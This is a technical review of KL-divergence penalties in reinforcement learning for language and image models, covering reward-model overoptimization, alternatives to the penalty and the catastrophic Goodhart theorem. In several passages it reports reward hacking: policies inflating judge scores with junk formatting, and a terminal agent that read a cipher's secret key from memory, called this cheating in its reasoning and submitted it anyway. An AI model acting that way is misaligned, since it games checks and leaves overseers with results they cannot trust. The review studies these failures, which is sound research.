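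After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model gave harmful responses to 88.9% of test requests with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the weighted constraint. This reduction depended partly on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without that warmup, the constrained model gave harmful responses to 29.1% of requests. The model could still learn harmless tasks under the constraint. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the constraint. Setting the coefficient to 2 at every position reduced harmful responses to 0.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 2.1%.

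Penalizing early divergence heavily works here because the original model's first words were worth keeping. In RLHF, the reference is usually an SFT model whose openings may be what training should improve, and a heavy penalty there would block Wang and colleagues' two-token gain. A schedule based on position also assumes that the decisive tokens come early. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the choices after the opening word added 5.2 points of accuracy, more than the opening word did, and they occurred wherever the two models disagreed.

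## Does the penalty prevent overoptimization?

The case for a KL penalty depends on two claims. There is strong evidence for the first, that reward model scores become less reliable as the policy diverges from the reference. The second, that the penalty gives better responses than a shorter training run would, is still disputed.

### Early signs of a decline

Stiennon et al. (2020) trained policies with different values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference, their summaries first improved and then got worse, but the reward model kept predicting improvement. Its predictions eventually became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

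Two years later, Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without collecting new judgments. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model used in training gave higher scores. Small reward models were less robust than large ones. The gap between the scores shows how much of the reward came from the quirks of one model. It can't reveal mistakes that both models share, such as a preference for long answers throughout the data.

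### A gold reward model

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. They started with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had been supervised fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They reserved 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy with PPO. The gold model scored the resulting policies, but PPO did not use its scores.

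They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment, so most of their results describe what happens without one. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With the starting policy's average score set to 0, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d × (α − β′ log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

Here α and β′ are constants fitted to the data, and β′ is not the penalty coefficient β. If β′ were zero, the gold reward would grow in proportion to √KL, much as the proxy reward does. Because of the β′ term, each further increase in √KL raises the gold reward by less, and eventually lowers it.

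The slope of the curve, α − β′ − β′ log d, is zero at the peak, where KL = exp(2α/β′ − 2). If α is 2.5 times β′, the peak is at 20 nats, and if α is 3 times β′, it is at 55 nats. A modest improvement in β′ therefore allows much more divergence before quality declines. Dividing the formula by its peak value removes both constants. A policy at x times the peak's divergence has a share √x × (1 − ½ log x) of the largest possible gain:

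| Divergence, relative to the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gain in true quality | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

If the formula holds, a developer who cautiously stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses only 15% of the possible gain, while one who goes to four times the ideal loses 39%. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

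They also studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method they used the formula R(d) = d × (α − β′d). They chose it from data up to about 6 nats, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward accurately. The formula for reinforcement learning has some support from a later study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the quality of methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

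### Why quality falls, and where the peak lies

Random error in the proxy would not make true quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 3 points above average in true quality, and responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues associate this gap between proxy score and true quality with α. They attribute the actual decline in true quality, and most of β′, to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, which is the problem the KL penalty is supposed to address.

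The divergence at which the gold score peaked depended mainly on the reward model. The same α worked for proxies of every size, while β′ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also gave better gold scores, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was barely better than guessing. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

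However, a KL budget that suits one optimization method may not suit another. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues note that policy changes unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, repeating the training with several penalty coefficients. With the larger coefficients, the divergence levelled off. At any given divergence, the proxy reward was higher with a penalty than without one, but the gold reward was the same. All the runs therefore followed a single curve of gold reward against divergence, and the penalty only determined how far along that curve each run went. For this reason,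 they compare the penalty to early stopping.

The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the paper's other experiments omitted it. Training with a penalty aims for a policy on the optimal reward–KL curve, so a penalised run should reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not increase the gold reward.

A penalty can still be useful even if it only imitates early stopping. An unpenalised run continues past the KL divergence at which true quality peaks unless someone stops it in time. With a suitable β, a run settles near that divergence, so its exact length matters less. But finding a suitable β requires the same measurements of true quality as finding when to stop. If β is too small, the run settles past the peak or doesn't settle at all.

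Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

### A small penalty with an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report a more favourable result for a small penalty combined with another safeguard. They trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting from the average an amount that grows with the models' disagreement. If three models score an answer 3, −1 and −2, the first method gives it −2, so an answer that exploits an error in only one model still scores low. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding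 a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

Like Gao and colleagues, they measured quality with a gold reward model, but the two results don't conflict, because an ensemble changes the proxy itself and so can change the whole curve of true quality against divergence. The penalty then only has to stop the policy from going too far along a better curve. The ensemble result is hard to generalize, because an ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake. Two of the 2026 studies below also tested ensembles. In one, they did worse than a single reward model, and in the other, an ensemble did worse on summarization but better on general instructions.

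### The penalty as a baseline

Recent papers that propose new defences against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, usually compare them with a KL-penalised policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They theorise that flawed rewards often have sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, and that penalising large gradients steers training toward flatter regions. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the results. The table gives the share of responses that the judge preferred to reference answers.

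| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts. If the KL penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little, yet it added 4 to 9 points. This is the best evidence that the two aren't equivalent, but it isn't conclusive. The penalised runs had an extra setting to tune, β, and the team tried two to five values of it for each model size. When they repeated the whole procedure at 1.5 billion parameters with new supervised models and reward models, the penalised policy's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a wider spread than the differences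 between methods. Their algorithm also made only one update per batch and so had none of PPO's clipping, which may have made the KL penalty more useful.

The penalty made the largest difference when the judge was a small language model that saw the correct solution and scored each answer to a school mathematics problem from 1 to 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 1.9% without a penalty, 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty. The unpenalised policies had learned to raise their scores with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. When an exact check of the answer replaced the judge, the KL penalty didn't help. It left the larger model's accuracy almost unchanged (72.4% against 72.9%) and lowered the smaller model's from 52.1% to 44.2%.

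### A baseline that peaks and collapses

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts and evaluated it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model preferred the supervised model's summaries to human-written ones 15.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 0.01 raised this to 55.8% at its best point, but it fell to 21.0% by the end of 2,000 steps. Training ended at 60.0% when they combined the same penalty with their own method, which gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would reverse the decision to encourage or discourage it.

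The gold reward of the penalised baseline peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses fell toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The penalty therefore failed to keep the policy where the proxy was accurate.

The penalty didn't always fail. On the same task, the penalised Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 27.3% to 66.9%, and the one with 3 billion rose from 35.6% to 89.9%. But on AlpacaFarm, the smaller policy fell from 37.8% to 26.9% and the larger from 47.9% to 42.3%.

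The 21.0% result may be due as much to the choice of β as to the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on the same task, with the same gold model as the judge, and their KL-penalised policy won 62.2% of comparisons. (Ackermann is an author of both papers.) They trained their reward model on 278,496 comparisons, whereas Ono and colleagues used about 116,000. For β, Ono and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, whereas Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.08, all in the gap between 0.01 and 0.1. If only a narrow band of coefficients works well, a coarse search can easily miss it and make the penalty look worse than it is.

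Ackermann and colleagues also got better results with the same penalty by replacing the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. By the tilting formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds have the same ideal policy as one round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one round at 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was considerably higher with the resets. The Pythia policy's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, and resets also helped two of the three other models tested. At equal divergence from the original model, the policies trained with resets had higher gold rewards than those trained at any fixed β. Gao and colleagues' single curve may hold for different strengths of a fixed penalty, but the path that training takes can evidently affect the gold reward too.

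### Image generators

Text-to-image models show the same trade-off. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. They then measured qualities that the training had not rewarded, including image diversity and scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences between images.

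| Training | GenEval (rewarded) | HPSv3 (not rewarded) | Diversity (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The KL penalty preserved image quality but lost much of the gain on the test. GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. It also periodically resets the reference and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. Without this extra weighting, its HPSv3 score was 8.61 and its diversity 19.98, so the selective penalty alone preserved quality less well than the ordinary penalty.

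These comparisons use equal numbers of steps. An unpenalised run might also have kept good image quality if it had been stopped when its GenEval score reached 0.81, so the table can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of early stopping.

A second experiment rewarded drawing the right number of objects, from one to nine, and the penalty mostly slowed learning. Accuracy reached 0.77 with no penalty, 0.56 at β = 0.01 and 0.41 at β = 0.04. On requests for ten objects, which were not in the training data, the three policies scored 0.28, 0.27 and 0.09, while the starting model scored 0.01. The strongest penalty therefore mostly suppressed a real ability here.

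### Limiting damage or repairing the reward

Critics object that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the flaw. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that such safeguards suppress potentially valuable improvement and obscure the question of what the objective should be. Ono and colleagues say that the penalty controls how far a policy moves, while their method controls the direction. GARDO is based on a similar idea, that only responses with misleading scores need a penalty.

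There is good evidence that repairing the reward can achieve more than a penalty alone. Retraining the reward model during the run, to keep it accurate on the policy's current responses, raised the final win rate of Ono and colleagues' penalised baseline from 21.0% to 57.6%, though in a single run. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from fresh labels. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the gold reward rises by β′ × d × log k. At the distance where gold reward peaks with a single reward model, four stages would give 2.4 times the gain of one. The calculation assumes that the fitted constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it must break down when the stages become very short.

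A defender of the penalty can reply that its purpose was never to repair the reward. Fresh labels cost money, every reward model has some errors left, and a developer needs protection from those that nobody has found. A standard result in probability, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, makes the protection precise. Wang and colleagues apply it to the average size of the reward model's error over the policy's responses. For any positive number λ,

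average error ≤ (1/λ) × (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ × error)])

where E_ref is the average over the reference's responses. The last term does not depend on the policy, so a limit on divergence is also a limit on how wrong the scores can be on average.

In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a trick answer, the reward model's only mistake is a 6-point error on the trick answer. At β = 1 the best policy is 0.14 nats from the reference. With the best choice of λ, the inequality limits the average error to 0.29 points, and the actual average is 0.08. At β = 0.25 the divergence is 6.04 nats, the limit is 5.49 and the actual average is 5.43, close to the maximum of 6. The limit therefore gives useful protection at small divergences but almost none at 6 nats. It also depends on how often the reference produces badly mis-scored responses, which developers can't easily measure, and there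 is no limit if extreme errors are common enough to make the last term infinite.

Ono and colleagues found that their method still needed the penalty. At β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without the method, and they describe the method and the penalty as complementary. Wang and colleagues don't use a KL penalty. Their method adds a bonus for promising responses that the policy may be neglecting, and the bonus grows with the KL divergence from the reference because they expect the reward model's errors to grow with it. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Neither baseline had a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would beat a well-tuned penalty.

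## Training without a KL penalty

A program can compute the reward in place of a learned model. It can check the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem against a known answer, or run tests on code the policy writes. Many developers trained reasoning models this way in 2025 and 2026, and many of them set β to zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, names six projects that dropped the KL term and two that kept it and report substantial improvements.

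### The stated reasons

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that several later systems borrowed from, omits the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the original, but that a model learning to reason at length may have to move a long way. Because policies tend to exploit reward models, DAPO instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

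Later reports give other reasons for omitting the KL term. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, excludes it for reasoning tasks and describes the rewards there as highly precise, since a program can often check the answer. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on that model's successor, says the term was left out to speed up improvement. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the omission common practice and reports that it caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the term because the team's two GPUs could not hold a reference model as well as the policy.

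The argument from precise rewards can be made exact for a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reference solves a problem with probability p. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to its right answers. The KL divergence of that policy from the reference is log(1/p) nats, which is 0.7 nats for a problem the reference solves half the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Lowering β further has almost no effect, because no response can score more than 1. Learned scores usually have no such ceiling, which is how the trick answer in the earlier example could end up with nearly all of the policy's probability.

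Given these small numbers, a policy could in principle become much more accurate at reasoning while staying within 10 nats of its reference. But in practice, training diverges more than necessary, and reasoning responses are long (the DAPO recipe allows up to 20,480 tokens). If a 5,000-token response diverges by 0.02 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is then 1 point, equal to the reward for a correct answer. The penalty therefore discourages long reasoning even when every step is sound.

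### Tests with and without the penalty

The DAPO recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Its report divides that gain among five changes, and removing the KL term is not one of them, so the result does not show that the penalty was harmful.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on problems with checkable answers. One had the KL term in the loss, one had it in the reward, and one had no KL term. The version without the KL term had the best average score on three benchmarks and the longest responses. They add that dropping the penalty saves computation and leaves one less setting to tune.

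Longer responses are not necessarily better, though. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained a model to translate and found that responses grew longer without the penalty, but most of the improvement in translation quality came before this growth.

An experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is often cited as evidence against the KL penalty. The team continued training a model that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning, and added a k3 loss. The divergence from the reference fell quickly toward zero, and accuracy on AIME levelled off. Since the divergence fell, the policy must have started some way from the reference, so the penalty was probably undoing what the model had learned in the first stage. Moving the reference to the new starting point, as Ackermann and colleagues did with their resets, would have avoided this. The result is evidence against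 a penalty toward an outdated reference, and weaker evidence against penalties in general.

Other tests favoured a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on questions about the layout of filmed spaces easily collapsed at β = 0, but a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) found that models handling both images and text learned faster and reasoned better without the penalty, but trained more steadily and did consistently better on general benchmarks with it.

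Agents that work in many steps are harder to train stably. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing software or processing data. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so their recipe sets β to 0. They mention this in passing and did not systematically compare coefficients.

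They limited the collapse in other ways, such as using larger groups of responses per prompt. They also tested the model every 100 steps and kept the version that scored highest on a separate benchmark, a form of early stopping. Their final model completed 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 21% before training. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another project on terminal agents, also uses PPO's clipping with no KL term.

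### What keeps an unpenalised policy close

PPO's clipping slows a policy's drift but doesn't limit the total. In Gao and colleagues' runs, clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. One possible reason is that the penalty, unlike clipping, steers training toward the changes that gain the most proxy reward per nat of KL, including changes that exploit the reward model's errors. Nobody has tested this explanation.

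Clipping restrains only some of the policies trained without a KL penalty. It matters in the DAPO recipe, which makes 16 updates on each batch. With the usual 20% margin, a token with a probability of 1% can rise little above 1.2% in one batch. The DAPO team thought this held back unusual but useful choices, so they raised the upper margin to 28%. Hu and colleagues make only one policy update per batch. When that update is computed, the policy is still identical to the one that wrote the responses, so the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every token and clipping has no effect. Their policy moves slowly because its learning rate is small.

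Training on a policy's own responses may also keep it close to the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at equal performance on a new task. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already writes, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one near the starting model.

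A policy that learns to answer correctly can stay much closer to the reference than one that learns to reproduce a particular solution. If the reference answers correctly 1% of the time, a policy that always answers correctly can have a KL divergence from it of as little as 4.6 nats. If the training data contains one written solution of 200 tokens, and the reference gives each token a probability of 50%, a policy that always reproduces that solution exactly has a KL divergence of 139 nats.

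Shenfeld and colleagues also found that models forget more the further they diverge from the reference policy. In small-scale experiments with an image classifier, divergence on the new task predicted the loss of old abilities across runs with an R² of 0.96. The best predictor was KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This is strong evidence of a relationship in a simple setting, but it does not show that language models trained for much longer stay close enough to the reference policy to forget little.

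The evidence from larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.1% for its base model and 69.2% for the official chat version. It gained general ability without a penalty. The GLM-5 team, however, trained for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation, and warns that such a sequence can wear away skills learned earlier. Its remedy is a final stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation, in which models saved at the end of earlier stages act as teachers. The policy writes responses to the teachers' training prompts, and the advantage of each token is

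log(π_teacher / π)

This is the negative of the token's log-ratio, with the teacher as the reference. Its average over the policy's own responses is −KL(π‖π_teacher), computed per token. The team therefore removed the KL term from reasoning training and later ran a stage that consisted almost entirely of a KL term, with several references and no other reward.

### Drift between the sampler and the trainer

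Recent recipes put more emphasis on another divergence, between the policy that generates responses and the policy that the training code updates. The two policies can differ because asynchronous training uses responses from an older version of the policy, or because the generation software rounds numbers differently than the training code does.

These differences matter because the update is designed for responses sampled from the policy being trained. If the generating software picks a token 10% of the time and the training software gives it a probability of 1%, the token appears ten times too often in the data, so its reward has ten times too much influence. Over thousands of tokens, such errors can destabilise a run.

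The usual remedies correct the affected tokens or discard them:

- The Olmo 3 recipe multiplies the loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap on the ratio.
- The GLM-5 recipe ignores a token in reasoning training if the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2. In asynchronous training it also discards responses that began under a version of the policy that is too old.
- Ivison and colleagues ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much, and run the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

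A KL term can also limit how much the policy changes per batch if it penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no reference model, and gave its GRPO baseline a penalty of this kind with β = 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on a task that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rate rose during training. This result supports limiting the change per batch but does not test whether staying close to an SFT model helps.

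The update rule for Moonshot AI's Kimi models also compares the policy with a recent version of itself. As *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes it, each round minimises the average of

((1/η) × log(π/π_t) − r + b)²

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the group's average reward, and 1/η plays the role of β. The minimum is an exponential tilting of π_t. Because the next round starts from the result, the tilts accumulate, as they do with Ackermann and colleagues' resets. The rule limits each round's change but never pulls the policy back to where training began.

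Sampler drift and reference drift can therefore vary independently. A policy can move hundreds of nats from the reference over thousands of updates while the sampler and trainer agree almost perfectly. At the first training step, the policy is identical to the reference, but the sampler and trainer can already disagree about its probabilities. Ivison and colleagues encountered these numerical mismatches with Qwen 3.5, whose hybrid architecture makes them more common. Reducing sampler drift makes training follow the reward more closely, which helps only if the reward is right.

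### Learned rewards and weak checkers

The success of unpenalised training on checkable problems does not carry over to learned rewards. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) made an early comparison by training models to combine N numbers arithmetically to reach a target K. With an exact check as the reward and β = 0, performance rose throughout training. With a learned reward model, it rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy found responses unlike any the reward model had seen. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong penalty blocked learning and a weak one still let performance fall.

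In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with school mathematics, the KL penalty helped when a language model judged the answers, but not when an exact check did. In one run with a judge, true quality collapsed at the same time as the training gradient jumped in size. Such a jump could serve as a warning sign when nobody is measuring true quality. They warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking whenever a reward model or a language model scores the answers.

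Many β = 0 recipes already rely on such judges. The GLM-5 recipe uses "judge models or evaluation systems" to mark answers right or wrong in reasoning training. For general conversation, it combines fixed rules, learned reward models and language models that write evaluations, because learned reward models give steady signals but are easier to exploit.

The penalty also seems to matter more when nothing external checks the model's answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) calls the KL penalty a critical safeguard because it rewards a model for confidence in its own answers. The penalty's strength made little difference on mathematics tests similar to the training problems, but the paper recommends tuning it carefully for models that must generalise to other subjects. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such rewards on programming. In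 a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for confidence, a penalty of β = 0.005 only moderately slowed the collapse into ever shorter responses.

Programs that check answers can be weak too. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program could not grade them reliably, so their good results come from problems chosen to suit the program. In the visual-spatial study, the policy learned to leave its reasoning section empty, and when the team added a reward for length, some responses repeated the formatting tags.

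Ivison and colleagues measured how common the problem can be by having a language model audit the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated, each with its own automatic test. The auditing model judged that 76.4% of the tests were too weak to confirm that the task had been done properly, and that another 10.9% of the tasks exposed the answer in their files. The team repaired most of these and dropped the rest, but their trained model still cheated at times. In one benchmark task, it was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway, and received no credit.

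A KL penalty would probably do little against exploits like these. Suppose the reference solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and exploits a weak test in 5%, and both receive a reward of 1. A policy that always succeeds, with the same ratio of honest solutions to exploits, is only 1.4 nats from the reference, which gives a penalty of 0.03 points at β = 0.02. By the ratio formula, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the best penalised policy cheats in one in five of its successful attempts, the same share as the reference. Without the penalty, the objective does not determine this share, which may rise or fall during training depending on which kind of success is easier to learn. On a task that the reference can pass only by cheating, every success is an exploit whatever the value of β.

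## Rare responses with extreme rewards

A KL penalty does little to stop an exploit that the reference already uses in 5% of its attempts. It should do more against a response that the reference hardly ever writes, because the log-ratio for that response becomes large as the policy adopts it. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely even against such rare responses. If extreme proxy rewards are common enough among the reference's responses, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily close to zero.

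### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Suppose the reference writes a certain response once in a million attempts. The reward model mistakenly gives it 100,000 points and scores everything else at about 0. A policy that writes this response once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of

0.001 × log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

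The policy's average proxy reward is about 100 points higher. The rare response has become 1,000 times as likely, so its log-ratio is 6.9 nats, but the KL divergence stays small because it averages over all the policy's responses, and 999 in 1,000 of them are ordinary. The KL coefficient β would have to be nearly 17,000 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in reward.

Kwa and colleagues generalize this by writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of scoring above t falls as t rises. In a light-tailed distribution, this chance falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of its values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance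 falls more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, for example, raising t from 10 to 11 cuts it by 25%, but raising t from 100 to 101 cuts it by only 3%.

The proof picks a threshold t and scales up all the responses that score above it until their total probability is c/t. Each of them scores at least t, so together they add at least about c points to the average. The divergence is at most about

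(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so as t rises, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at c. The table gives the divergence for a gain of about 10 points.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Chance is e^−t | Normal distribution, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
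| 10,000 | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |

If rewards under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, putting a little probability on extreme rewards is a very inefficient way to raise the average. Shifting the whole distribution up by 10 points adds only 50 nats of KL divergence. The exponential distribution is the borderline case between light and heavy tails. With rate 1, the KL divergence needed for each extra point of average reward approaches 1 nat, so the penalised reward can grow without limit at any β below 1.

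With a heavy tail, the formula for the best policy, π*, fails for every β, because Z, the total that makes the tilted probabilities add up to 1, is infinite. A second theorem shows that if true quality V is light-tailed, a policy close to the reference can have only slightly better average quality. So there are policies with unlimited proxy reward whose true quality is no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the first of the blog posts that became the paper, objected that returning to the starting quality isn't much of a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for a model completely losing an old skill as it learns a new one.

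The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. At an ordinary fixed β, always writing the 100,000-point response is better in the example than the low-divergence policy, because it gets vastly more reward at a divergence of 13.8 nats. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely in general that reward and divergence both grow. Training also has to sample the response, which would appear about twice in a run of two million samples, like Ziegler and colleagues', if the policy stayed at the reference.

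A commenter on a later post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, pointed out that a response this rare, with enough reward to change the policy, should be trivial to catch as an outlier during training. The reply agreed for current methods but raised a concern about future ones that optimise better or that people can't observe so easily.

### When the error does no harm

The contrasting theorem assumes that the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, so knowing how good a response is gives no information about the error. If quality also has no upper limit, the average true quality of the best policy rises without limit as β falls to zero.

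Since the reward model's score U is the sum of true quality V and error X, exponential tilting multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the tilted policy's true quality has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only increases the KL divergence. Suppose quality and error are both normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 2 points of quality and 0.5 points of error, at a divergence of 2.5 nats. With a perfect reward model, it would gain the same 2 points of quality at a divergence of 2 nats.

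Kwa and colleagues also checked the contrast by simulating best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. With normal error, quality kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed error, quality usually rose at first, then began to fall once n reached a few hundred or a thousand, even though the error had half the standard deviation of quality. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, a Lévy distribution, selection never helped.

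Intuitively, when two light-tailed quantities have a very high sum, both are usually fairly high, because an extreme value of either is very unlikely. With heavy tails, one extreme value usually accounts for the whole sum, and if error has the heavier tail, that value is usually the error.

Neither theorem describes an actual reward model exactly. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and the tail must end there. The practical question is whether very large scores are common enough below that maximum to behave like a heavy tail.

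### Tests on open reward models

To test whether reward model scores are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a much less realistic reference than a chat model.

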